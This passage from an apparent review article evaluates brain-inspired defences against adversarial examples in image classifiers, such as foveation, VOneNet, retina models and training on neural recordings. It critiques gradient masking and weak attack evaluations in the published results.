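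The high figures in the table are hard to trust. For both versions with noise, the one-step FGSM lowered accuracy more than PGD did, which is a sign of gradient masking. Pruning removed most of a network's connections, which is not a defence, yet the pruned network kept 56.8% accuracy under PGD, so PGD was evidently failing on some networks for technical reasons. Training on FGSM examples can also mask gradients, so the rise from 5.0% to 82.5% may not be a real gain. Vargas and colleagues included the ten-pixel attack because masking cannot stop it, but it does not test small changes to every pixel.

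They also list as advantages of their approach that gradient-based attacks tend to perform poorly when a system changes its input substantially, and that a constantly changing system may be impossible to attack repeatedly. Both effects make a defence harder to test, but neither shows that the defence has eliminated adversarial examples. The added noise did not consistently help. Against PGD, the enlargement method did better without it in three of four comparisons.

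### SAFER-AiD

SAFER-AiD combines all three facts about seeing in a filter that sits in front of an unchanged classifier. It divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 16 squares and then works as follows:

1. It keeps every pixel in one square, the "fovea", and a random 6% of the pixels elsewhere.
2. A network with memory combines this glimpse with earlier ones and draws a complete picture.
3. A second network uses the first one's memory to choose the next square, which must be a new one.
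4. After three glimpses, the classifier labels the latest reconstruction.

Liu and colleagues trained the drawing network on clean pictures only. They then used trial and error to train the network that chooses the squares, rewarding it each time the classifier gave a confident, correct label.

The sampling discards most of the attacker's changes. Three squares cover 3/16, or about 19%, of the picture. Each pixel outside them has a chance of 1 − 0.94³, or about 17%, of appearing in at least one glimpse, so about a third of all pixels reach the drawing network. But the attacker has altered those pixels too, and the three fully visible squares are supposed to be the most informative parts of the picture.

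It is difficult to judge how much the filter protects, because Liu and colleagues did not run an attack end to end through the complete defence. The choice of a square has no usable gradient, and they write that this "inherently defends against gradient-based adversarial attacks", which presents gradient masking as robustness. For a white-box test, they made a version that uses five fixed squares and omits the network that chooses where to look. They also tested the full system against a gradient attack, but without passing gradients through the choice of squares, and they acknowledge that this does not fairly assess what the learned eye movements add.

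| System on ImageNet | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with fixed squares | 23.3% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| ResNet-18 with full SAFER-AiD | 28.6% | 17.5% | 8.8% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 49.6% | 42.4% | 30.8% |
| ResNet-50 with fixed squares | 51.3% | 47.7% | 36.5% |
| ResNet-50 with full SAFER-AiD | 55.4% | 51.9% | 40.4% |

The fixed-square rows are more informative, but they also have problems. The filter still chooses the other pixels at random, and the description of the attack mentions 25 steps but no averaging over random draws. The results also depend strongly on the classifier. At 4/255, the same filter with fixed squares gave 6.2% with a ResNet-18 and 36.5% with a ResNet-50. If the filter removed the perturbation, it should help two similar networks about equally. An attack that averages over many draws would show whether the higher figure is real.

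For the black-box tests, Liu and colleagues made adversarial examples on one undefended classifier and tested them on others, with and without the filter. These attacks targeted neither the sampling nor the reconstruction. Another test used SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients. At a budget of 16/255, the filter raised average accuracy from 32.7% to 47.9%. But this attack was weak, since a good one would have reduced the undefended classifiers' accuracy to nearly zero.

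### Random crops and planned eye movements

A random crop and an eye movement both change which part of a picture a system processes. A program chooses a random crop without regard to the picture, while a person usually moves their eyes based on what they have already seen, including blurry information from the edge of vision. A planned movement can therefore find the most useful detail, but an attacker may also be able to influence where the system looks.

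This changes the mathematics of the attack. Let a be the sequence of places the system looks at, and π(a | x) the probability that it chooses them for picture x. The direction that most increases the average loss is

∇ₓ E[L(fₐ(x), y)] = E[ ∇ₓ L(fₐ(x), y) + L(fₐ(x), y) · ∇ₓ log π(a | x) ]

The first term measures how the perturbation affects the label when the gaze stays the same, and the second measures how the perturbation changes the gaze. For random crops, π does not depend on the picture, so the second term is zero and ordinary EoT is enough. For planned movements, an attack that omits the second term misses every perturbation that works by shifting the gaze away from the object. Liu and colleagues trained their gaze network with a closely related formula, so an attacker could estimate the second term similarly.

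SAFER-AiD is also one of the few defences that researchers have tested with both kinds of movement. Under two transfer attacks at 16/255, random choices of squares raised average accuracy by 6 to 18 points and learned choices raised it by 10 to 22, depending on the attack and the network used to make the adversarial examples. About two-thirds or more of the gain therefore needed no planning. The rest may come from better reconstructions, because the training rewarded correct labels on whatever pictures the system received, not resistance to attack specifically.

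Planned eye movements can improve recognition even without an attack. In *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026), the network classified more pictures correctly in at least one of a series of glimpses than it did when given the whole picture. But a real system would have to choose which glimpse's label to use, and the network generally recognised the extra pictures in only a few glimpses. Most changes of label came in the first few glimpses.

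In a recent design, the classifier itself selects where to look. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) modifies a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into small patches and compares them all with one another. At each stage, the modified network gives every patch information from its surroundings at three scales, then selects which patches to process and which to pass on unchanged. It needs only one pass, whereas a person looks at one place after another.

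Akkaya and colleagues report an average improvement of 27% over a standard, undefended vision transformer across 12 attacks, without adversarial training. The 27% is the gain over that network, not a robust accuracy. The model makes a yes-or-no choice about each patch, so the gradient of that choice is zero almost everywhere at test time. Training replaces the choice with one that has a usable gradient, and a convincing attack would need to do the same.

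### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan took their inspiration from microsaccades. They suggest that these small eye movements may make vision more robust as well as stop the image from fading, because the brain judges an object from a stream of slightly different images. Their system imitates this stream by giving a network four copies of a small colour picture at once, with resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, all enlarged to the same size. Each copy gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. In the comparison above, the shifts count as random crops rather than planned eye movements.

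The second part of the defence has nothing to do with the eyes. When an attack changes a network's final answer from "dog" to "car", most of its earlier layers still contain more evidence of a dog. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore trained a small classifier on each layer and combined their answers with a rule called CrossMax:

1. For each layer, subtract its highest logit from all its logits, so that its favourite class has a score of 0.
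2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer gives it.
3. Give each class its third-highest score across the layers, or its median score when combining separate networks of equal quality.

If three predictors give logits for "cat" and "dog" of (4, 1), (3, −1) and (0, 8), the averages are 2.33 for "cat" and 2.67 for "dog", so one very confident predictor overrides the other two. After the first step of CrossMax, the scores are (0, −3), (0, −4) and (−8, 0). The second step changes nothing here, and the medians are 0 for "cat" and −3 for "dog", so "cat" wins. CARSO's rule, by contrast, has the weakness that one confident reconstruction can decide its answer.

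Without adversarial training, a combination of three such systems reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, against the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences at 8/255. The multi-resolution input alone reached about 41% and 25%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that large changes designed to fool the system looked like the target class to people. They hypothesised that a model with this property will usually be robust.

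Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, 2024) trained the system with its public code and attacked it again. They had no access to the larger models that produced the highest published figures. The table shows how accuracy on 100 test images fell as they improved the attack. Each PGD row after the first adds to the attack in the row above.

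| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Examples made with averaging instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging gradients over random draws (EoT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two adaptive attacks on each picture | 10.9% | 13.6% |

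Robust accuracy therefore fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

Randomness was the first of two features of the defence that had masked its gradients. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around a picture and found sharp spikes, because each evaluation used different noise and shifts. Holding the random draw fixed made the surface much smoother, and averaging over many draws also revealed its overall slope. Zhang and colleagues averaged up to 100 gradients per step, compared with AutoAttack's 20.

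CrossMax caused the other problem. Each class's final score comes from whichever layer ranks third, so the gradient carries little information about most of the others. As the attacker raises that layer's score, a different layer ranks third and the gradient changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this and described it as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker. Zhang and colleagues got around it by attacking a copy that averaged the layers' logits instead. Pictures that fooled the copy also fooled the real system often enough to cut its robust accuracy by about a third or more.

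Zhang and colleagues ran a simple check that could have exposed the problem earlier. They retrained the system's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation size, then ran the original attack. A good attack should have found one every time, but this one succeeded on only 60% of pictures. The system also produced recognisable images under large attacks but resisted small ones poorly, which counts against the link between interpretable changes and robustness.

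The attackers' first report, in November 2024, put the system's robust accuracy near zero, but it too contained an error. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that their program measured each round of changes from the result of the previous round instead of from the original picture, so the changes could grow to 160/255 over 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the bug, and the figures above come from their corrected version. Fort's own attack, which stayed within the proper limit, left a stronger version of the system with more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a result he calls preliminary.

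Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the system, because they change what people see. At a lecture he showed two attacked pictures, one changed from a house to a road and the other from the sea to a mountain. Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly chose the same wrong labels as the system. Two pictures and a short list are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations looked meaningful. Fort's argument could explain the whole fall from 48% to 14% only if attacks within 8/255 changed the apparent class of about a third of all the test pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made few errors even at 16/255 when asked directly what a picture showed, although people may be less certain of CIFAR pictures because they are so small. Researchers could measure how often Fort's objection applies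 by showing people a random sample of the attacked pictures with the full list of 100 classes.

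## Imitating the visual cortex and training on brain recordings

Some defences copy properties that neuroscientists have measured in the visual system, such as the shapes of V1's filters or the variability of its neurons. Others train a network to reproduce recorded brain activity. The best-known front end modelled on V1, VOneNet, resists very small perturbations much better than an ordinary network, but it loses most of this advantage without its random noise. Training on recordings has helped networks handle some kinds of damaged picture. Random data have sometimes worked about as well as real V1 recordings. The earliest of these defences also illustrates the risk of gradient masking.

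### Saturated units

A neuron collects most of its inputs on branching fibres called dendrites. If dendrites simply added up their inputs, many tiny changes could combine into a large one, as they did in the linear classifier that mistook a 7 for a 3. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, point out that parts of a real dendrite behave like switches, so only about 10 to 100 connections can add up linearly. The attack on the 7 shifted the classifier's total over 784 pixels by 1.23. If 16 branches summed 49 pixels each, the attack would shift each branch's sum by only 0.077. A switch-like branch would change its output only if its sum was already that close to its switching point.

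Nayebi and Ganguli did not build such branches. They kept ordinary units, which sum all their inputs, and trained them to stay saturated. A saturated unit operates on a flat part of its response curve, where a small change in input barely alters the output. One common curve is the sigmoid, σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), which flattens out near 0 and near 1. They added a penalty to the usual loss,

λ · Σₗ Σᵢ φ(hᵢˡ)

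where hᵢˡ is the input to unit i in layer l, and φ is large when the unit is far from saturation. For a sigmoid, φ(h) = σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), which is the slope of the curve.

When FGSM changed each pixel of MNIST digits by 0.25, a saturated convolutional network kept 98.45% accuracy, even though it had never trained on adversarial examples. An ordinary network kept 5.62%, and one trained on FGSM examples kept 83.83%. Nayebi and Ganguli also reported strong resistance to iterative attacks. They noted that the trained weights had a few extreme values among many small ones, as do the strengths of connections in the brain.

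Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017) offered a simpler explanation in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They trained fully connected networks with the same penalty and examined the gradients. In the sigmoid network, every element of the gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of the pictures. FGSM left those pictures unchanged, so the network still classified them correctly.

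Rounding can produce such zeros. If a sigmoid unit has an input of 20, its output differs from 1 by about two billionths. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the output to 1, so the computed slope, σ(1 − σ), is zero. Dividing the input by four gives almost the same output, 0.993, but a slope of 0.0066, which an attacker can use. Brendel and Bethge did essentially this, computing the gradient on a copy of the network with less steep sigmoids and then testing the resulting pictures on the original. Accuracy was 96.6% under plain FGSM and 1.7% under their attack. For a network with another common type of unit, they scaled down the final scores instead, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%.

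They did not have Nayebi and Ganguli's code, so they could not be certain that the original networks failed for the same reason. But their copies reproduced the robustness until a one-step attack defeated them, so there is little reason to believe the original figures. The argument about dendrites remains untested because the networks copied the dendrites' saturation but not their limited sums.

### Networks that resemble V1

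The case for copying V1 began with a correlation reported by Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. They measured how well the activity of each of 30 convolutional networks predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1 to 450 pictures, then attacked the networks with PGD. Networks that predicted V1 better were also more robust, with a correlation of 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks.

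The correlation between robustness and similarity to V1 does not show which produces the other. The three adversarially trained networks predicted V1 better than any of the rest, although their training used no brain data. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* likewise reports that robustness makes networks more like V1. Robust training and evolution may both favour the same filters, but installing those filters would not necessarily make a network robust, so Dapello and colleagues tested whether it does.

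Their VOneNet replaces the first block of an existing network with a fixed model of V1, followed by a small trainable layer that connects it to the rest. The V1 model has 512 channels, each of which covers the picture at 56 by 56 positions, and it works in three stages:

1. Each channel applies a Gabor filter, a striped patch that fades towards its edges. It responds to stripes or edges of a particular width and angle.
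2. Half the channels imitate simple cells and half imitate complex cells. A simple cell outputs its filter's response if it is positive and zero otherwise. A complex cell combines the squared responses of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, so it responds to an edge even if the edge moves slightly or swaps its dark and light sides.
3. Random noise changes every output.

With x′ measured across the stripes and y′ along them, a Gabor filter is

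G(x′, y′) = exp( −x′²/2σₓ² − y′²/2σᵧ² ) · cos( 2πf x′ + φ )

The frequency f sets the width of the stripes, σₓ and σᵧ set the size and shape of the patch, and φ sets the position of the stripes within it. Dapello and colleagues drew these values and the angles of the filters from published measurements of monkey V1. The filters do not change during training.

The noise copies the variability of real neurons. If a monkey sees the same picture repeatedly, a V1 neuron fires a different number of spikes each time, and the variance of the count is roughly equal to its mean. VOneNet therefore turns a response r into

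r + √r · η

where η is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The designers scaled the responses to match the average for V1 neurons over 25 milliseconds, 0.324 spikes. The noise on such a response has a standard deviation of √0.324, or 0.57, so it is larger than the response itself. Later layers can still extract a signal by pooling many units. Averaging 100 independent units with the same mean response reduces the noise to 0.057.

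### VOneNet's results on ImageNet

Dapello and colleagues attacked the complete network with PGD in three norms, averaging ten gradients at each step because of the noise. The table gives average accuracy over these attacks and over 15 kinds of ordinary corruption, such as blur and fog. The third network was trained with noise designed to fool it and with photographs repainted in other styles.

| Network (all based on ResNet-50) | Clean | Attacks | Corruptions |
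|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Adversarially trained at 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| Trained on noise and repainted pictures | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |
| VOneNet | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

VOneNet almost matched adversarial training against these attacks without training on adversarial examples, and it lost far less clean accuracy. The claim that it outperforms the best existing defences by about 3 points is based on the average of the last two columns, which is 45.6% for VOneNet and 42.3% for adversarial training. VOneNet does not rank first in either column, and it scores only 1.2 points higher than the ordinary network on corruptions.

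The attacks were also very small, with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/1020 to 1/255, at most an eighth of the usual budget. A change of 1/1020 is a quarter of one brightness step, so saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit format would normally erase it. Testing at these budgets can reveal differences between fragile networks, but it gives little evidence about larger attacks.

In a review published by NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, a reviewer complained that it cited the right work on testing defences but did not follow it. The published paper describes several checks. Accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew and eventually reached zero, and more PGD steps made the attack stronger. Both results suggest that VOneNet's gradients are useful to an attacker. Averaging over random draws was also sound practice. At these small budgets, at least part of the gain is probably real.

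### Filters and noise

Dapello and colleagues then removed or altered parts of the V1 model, retrained the network each time and repeated the tests. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the complete VOneNet.

| Change to the V1 model | Clean | Attacks | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter properties drawn uniformly | −0.5 | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| No filters for fine detail | −4.7 | −3.8 | +1.9 |
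| No filters for coarse detail | +0.1 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| No complex cells | +0.8 | −4.5 | +0.6 |
| No simple cells | −2.1 | −2.0 | −4.8 |
| No noise | +2.6 | −30.6 | +1.5 |

The noise contributes far more to VOneNet's robustness than any other part. Without it, accuracy under attack is about 20.5%, only 4 points above the ordinary network, while the complete model gains almost 35 points. Yet the versions with and without noise predict real V1 responses about equally well, so a network can closely resemble V1 by this measure and still be vulnerable to attack.

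When the researchers added the same noise, without the filters, to an ordinary ResNet-50 after its first block, the combined score for attacks and corruptions rose by less than half as much as it did with the full V1 model. They concluded that the filters and the noise reinforce each other.

The filters and training with noise can appear to reinforce each other even if they work independently, because accuracy measures only whether an attack succeeds. Suppose a perturbation is three times as large as it needs to be to fool the ordinary network. If the filters halve its effect, it is still 1.5 times as large as necessary. The same is true if training with noise doubles the size an attacker needs. Each protection fails alone, but with both, the perturbation is only 0.75 times the necessary size, so the attack fails.

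Noise might also have protected VOneNet merely by making the attack's gradients unreliable. To check, Dapello and colleagues trained a network with noise, then turned the noise off for both the attack and the test. The network kept over half of the robustness it had gained from noise. PGD now had exact gradients, so this part of the gain came from what the later layers had learned. The rest may be real protection, or ten gradients per step may have been too few for the attack.

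*Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) again tested the parts separately, with less favourable results. With the Gabor filters but no noise, the network had no robustness to PGD or AutoAttack. With the noise but fixed random filters in place of the Gabor filters, it had slight robustness to AutoAttack and none to PGD with 20 steps. AutoAttack should be at least as strong as PGD, so even the slight robustness may be an artefact of the noise. The paper proposes replacing the V1 model with a wavelet scattering transform, a fixed set of filters from signal processing, but noise was important in that version too.

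Experiments that found a benefit from Gabor filters without noise are less convincing. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) reports that such filters raised the accuracy of a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 from 23.63% to 30.11% under attacks of size 8/255. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy rose from 5.84% to 14.57%. But an attack that leaves an undefended network with 23.63% accuracy is missing many adversarial examples, and the filters may have raised accuracy only by making the attack miss more of them.

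Adding blurring to a network is simpler than adding a V1 model and can work as well. Many networks shrink their feature maps by keeping only some of the values, which can turn fine patterns into false coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. Blurring before each reduction prevents this. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* compares an AlexNet with such blurring to an AlexNet with VOneNet's front end. The two were about equally robust to adversarial perturbations, and both were more robust than the standard AlexNet. The study also used pictures generated to produce nearly the same activity in a network as a natural photograph did. People recognised the pictures made from the blurring network much more often than those made from the network with VOneNet's front end, so by this test the blurring network was closer to human vision.

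In *A Combination of Noise and Bilateral Filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add Gaussian noise to the image and apply a bilateral filter, without using a model of V1. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving most weight to those that are both close by and similar in brightness. This smooths faint texture but keeps strong edges. They conclude from a theoretical analysis that noise and filtering protect in complementary ways, and in their experiments the gain from combining the two exceeded the sum of their separate gains.

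Combined with adversarial training, the method ranked second on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, by accuracy under AutoAttack, while using about 35% as much training computation as leading defences. If the method still adds noise at test time, a fair ranking would need an attack that averages over random draws of that noise. But the result is consistent with the simpler interpretation of VOneNet, in which many kinds of filter could replace the Gabor filters.

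### Receptive fields, the retina and the thalamus

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the picture that affects it, together with the pattern it responds to there. VOneNet bases the properties of its receptive fields on biological measurements. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) tested whether this matters. They built one version of the V1 model that followed the biological distributions and another that drew each property uniformly and independently from the same range. They removed the noise from both, so that only the filters differed, and trained four copies of each on Tiny ImageNet.

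On corrupted pictures, the uniform version was 8.72% less accurate than the biological one, which was 7.85% more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-18. These differences are relative, so if the ordinary network scored 25%, the biological version would score about 27.0% and the uniform version about 24.6%. The uniform filters therefore gave no benefit. The biological version was better on all 15 kinds of corruption.

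Barbulescu and colleagues traced the difference to filters with very fine stripes and very small receptive fields, which respond strongly but are rare in V1. The biological version included hardly any of these filters, but in the uniform version they had a large influence on later layers.

None of these tests involved an attack, so the "robustness" in the title means robustness to corruptions only. The earlier ablation did include an attack, and the uniform filters did as well as the biological ones, since the difference of 0.4 points was smaller than the variation between training runs. There is no evidence that matching V1's distribution of filters helps against an adversary.

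The same limit applies to a model of the stages before V1. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) describes a front end that imitates the retina and the relay station in the thalamus. The front end first adjusts for the average light level around each point. Then, in each of three colour channels and one brightness channel, a filter subtracts the signal around a point from the signal at its centre, which emphasises edges and spots. The brightness channel also divides its output by the local contrast, as certain retinal cells seem to do.

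On corrupted Tiny ImageNet pictures, this front end improved a ResNet-18 by about 12% in relative terms. VOneNet's front end without noise improved it by 10.3%, and the two in sequence improved it by about 18%. With a VGG16 network, the gains were 13.7%, 2.8% and 20.7%, respectively. All versions lost a little accuracy on clean images. The V1 model's contribution evidently depends considerably on the network behind it.

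Adjusting for light and contrast should help with fog or poor lighting, which change a whole region in a similar way, but it could make an attack easier. If a patch of sky has a contrast of 0.02 and an attacker adds a fine pattern with a contrast of 0.03, the total contrast is about 0.036, and dividing by it gives the attacker's pattern a size of 0.83. In a patch of grass with a contrast of 0.2, the same pattern would shrink to about 0.15. Dividing by contrast therefore gives the attacker more influence in smooth areas. Piper and colleagues did not test attacks, so it is unclear how much this matters in a complete network.

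### Sparse coding and competition between units

V1 has many more output fibres than input fibres, around 50 times as many in macaques, but only a small share of its neurons respond strongly to any one picture. Sparse coding explains this as an efficient way to describe natural scenes. A large dictionary of small patterns, Φ, is available, and the code a for a picture x should rebuild the picture from as few of them as possible:

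min over a of ½‖x − Φa‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity. When the patterns are learned from natural pictures, many of them resemble Gabor filters.

A network can find the code through lateral inhibition, in which active units suppress others with similar patterns. Suppose that two units' patterns overlap by 0.8, that the picture matches the first with a strength of 1.0 and the second with 0.8, and that the threshold λ is 0.2. The first unit settles at 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. It inhibits the second by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which leaves the second an input of 0.16, below the threshold. The second unit stays silent unless an attacker raises its match by more than 0.04, so competition blocks some small changes. But any change in the first unit's match changes its output by the same amount.

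In *Modeling Biological Immunity to Adversarial Examples*, Kim, Rego and colleagues (2020) combined this kind of sparse coding with a detailed model of the retina. Their artificial retina turns a picture into spikes over 128 milliseconds. One set of cells responds to light areas and another to dark ones, and other cells inhibit their neighbours. The system counts the spikes, uses the counts to weight the original picture, and passes the result to the sparse coding network. Higher layers can also send feedback to lower ones.

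They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with PGD and compared ways of processing them before classification by a ResNet-50.

| Processing | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 9.5% |
| Total variation smoothing | 40.8% | 25.3% |
| Retina model | 46.8% | 30.2% |
| Retina and sparse coding | 48.8% | 35.4% |
| Retina, sparse coding and feedback | 48.2% | 35.7% |

The retina model accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement, sparse coding adds 5 points, and feedback makes almost no difference. Kim and colleagues conclude that the output is "inherently immune to adversarial examples", but the experiment cannot support this because the attack targeted only the ResNet-50. Nobody tried to find a perturbation that still works after passing through the retina model. Even a standard smoothing method more than doubled accuracy in the same test.

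Kim and colleagues also suggest that the retina removes most adversarial perturbations before they reach a person's cortex. The small effects that Veerabadran and colleagues later found with perturbations of 2/255 are evidence against this.

Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, designed a harsher form of competition and tested it much more thoroughly. For CIFAR-10, their encoder cuts the picture into overlapping squares of 4 by 4 pixels and compares each with 500 learned patterns. It keeps the 50 strongest matches and randomly discards 95% of those, which leaves two or three on average. It sets any remaining match below a threshold to zero and records only the sign of the others, scaled by a fixed number for each pattern. A decoder turns these codes into a picture-sized array for the classifier. All the training uses clean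 pictures.

Recording only the sign removes the weakness in the two-unit example, where changes passed straight through. For a pattern d and a perturbation δ with a budget of ε per pixel, the match can change by at most

|dᵀδ| ≤ ε‖d‖₁

If one unit is the most that the attacker's budget can move a match, the threshold is three units. Turning a positive code into a negative one would take a move of at least six units, so the attacker can't do it. The attacker can still push a match from 2.5 units to 3.5 and switch it on, or do the reverse. Discarding most matches at random trains the later layers not to depend on any single match.

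The system averages its outputs over ten random draws. Bakiskan and colleagues attacked it on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, averaging 40 gradients at each step and replacing the sign function with a smooth approximation.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.06% |
| White-box | 61.28% |
| Black-box, from an adversarially trained network | 57.76% |
| Transfer from a version with a different decoder | 39.53% |

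The black-box attack did more damage than the white-box one, a standard sign of gradient masking. The strongest attack used a copy of the defence whose decoder had learned to reconstruct the picture, which apparently gave the attacker clearer gradients. Bakiskan and colleagues designed this attack and reported accuracy under it as their main result, which few designers of brain-inspired defences have done. In their tests, three kinds of adversarial training kept accuracy between 42.05% and 45.79%.

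On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the defence kept 65.45% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 59.46% for the best adversarially trained network. That lead is uncertain because one change of decoder lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 22 points, and a further improvement to the attack might lower it on both data sets. Bakiskan and colleagues call for more research on adaptive attacks.

### Training on brain recordings

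Instead of modelling the visual system, researchers can train a classifier to respond to pictures as recorded neurons did. The loss then has two parts:

L = L_task + λ · L_brain

L_task penalises wrong labels, L_brain penalises differences between the network's activity and the recordings, and λ sets the balance. No unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron, so L_brain usually compares whole patterns of activity. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues, including Wieland Brendel, compared the similarities between pairs of pictures:

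L_brain = average over i, j of ( Sᵢⱼ^net − Sᵢⱼ^brain )²

Here Sᵢⱼ^brain measures the similarity between the brain's responses to pictures i and j, and Sᵢⱼ^net does the same for a layer of the network. If two pictures have a similarity of 0.9 in the brain and 0.4 in the network, they contribute 0.25 to the average. Training makes the network's responses to the two pictures more alike.

Li and colleagues recorded neural responses in mouse V1. Because single responses are noisy, they fitted a model to the recordings and used its predictions as the training target. According to Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026) in *Monkey upload*, a ResNet-18 trained this way became more robust to random noise and to adversarial attacks. The images were greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 pictures. Dapello and colleagues objected that mice see much less sharply than people, and that the method does not reveal which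 property of V1 helped.

Training a network on V1 recordings may improve it for reasons unrelated to V1, because adding almost any second task limits what a network can learn, and that alone can help. In 2020, Callie Federer and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-100 together with recordings from macaque V1. The network classified pictures better and coped better with wrong labels in its training data. But the gains were similar when they replaced the recordings with random numbers that had similar statistics, or shuffled the recordings so that each went with the wrong picture. In 2022, Pirlot and colleagues found that noise worked about as well as V1 recordings. Neither result directly concerns adversarial attacks, but both show why any claim about the benefits of recordings needs a comparison with noise or shuffled recordings.

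In 2021 Shahd Safarani and colleagues trained a larger network, VGG-19, to both classify Tiny ImageNet pictures and predict responses in monkey V1. It became more robust to 9 of 14 kinds of corruption, and the improvement grew steadily with the amount of neural data. This suggests the recordings mattered, although increasing the amount of shuffled data might also strengthen its effect. Like the comparison of receptive fields, this result concerns corruptions rather than adversarial images.

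Later areas may be better targets than V1, whose neurons respond differently if the picture moves even slightly. In 2022 Dapello, now working with Kohitij Kar and others, aligned a late stage of a network with recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT). They started from a network already trained on ImageNet and used a measure called centred kernel alignment. In its simplest form, this is

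CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

X holds the network's responses and Y holds the neurons' responses. Each has one row per picture, with each column's average subtracted. The bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 when the two sets of responses arrange the pictures in the same way, even if the individual units differ, and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

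The aligned network better predicted responses in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, even in animals and to pictures left out of training. Its answers also agreed more closely with people's, and it was more robust to adversarial attacks. This is the most direct evidence that training on recordings from a later visual area can help defend against such attacks.

Jain and colleagues tried to extend this approach to several visual areas at once. They trained a small network on CIFAR-100 together with macaque recordings from 166 neurons in V1, 88 sites in V4 and 168 sites in IT. They ran each version ten times with different random starting points and tested it on 19 kinds of corruption, but not on adversarial attacks. They compared three forms of L_brain. DCCA transforms the network's and the brain's responses to maximise their correlation. VICReg pulls the two responses to each picture together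 while keeping the features varied. InfoNCE trains the network's response to a picture to match the brain recording for that picture more closely than the recordings for other pictures.

The benefits were small. With DCCA, aligning all three areas did not significantly improve accuracy on any corruption, while aligning IT alone helped on pixelation and JPEG compression. With all three areas aligned, VICReg helped on contrast, saturation, fog and frost. InfoNCE helped only on contrast, according to the detailed results, though the abstract reports improvement on two corruptions. The network was also weak to begin with, at about 45% accuracy on clean pictures.

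As a control, shuffling the recordings made the network trained with DCCA much worse on every corruption. Jain and colleagues take this as evidence that DCCA is sensitive to the structure of the data. But DCCA with real recordings was no better than training without any, so the comparison shows only that shuffled recordings do harm. InfoNCE did equally well with real and shuffled recordings, so its gain on contrast did not depend on what the neurons had responded to. The best evidence that real recordings help comes from VICReg, which did better with them on contrast, fog and frost than with shuffled recordings or none.

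Human brain imaging could provide data from many more subjects and pictures than electrodes in monkeys can. In 2019 Tim Kietzmann and colleagues trained networks to match magnetoencephalography recordings, which measure the magnetic fields of brain activity from outside the head. They wanted to compare how feedforward and recurrent networks reproduce the timing of that activity, not to study robustness to attacks.

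Existing recordings also only weakly constrain how a network responds to the slightly altered pictures an attacker would use. Jain and colleagues' V4 and IT data cover 3,200 pictures, and the loss rewards the network for responding correctly to those, but it does not directly penalise a large change in response when an attacker alters one slightly. Recordings of neurons' responses to perturbed pictures would fill this gap. Guo, Lee and colleagues made some in monkeys, but they also found that IT sites were slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks, so copying individual sites faithfully might not make a network more robust than adversarial training does.

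## Comparison with adversarial training under strong attacks

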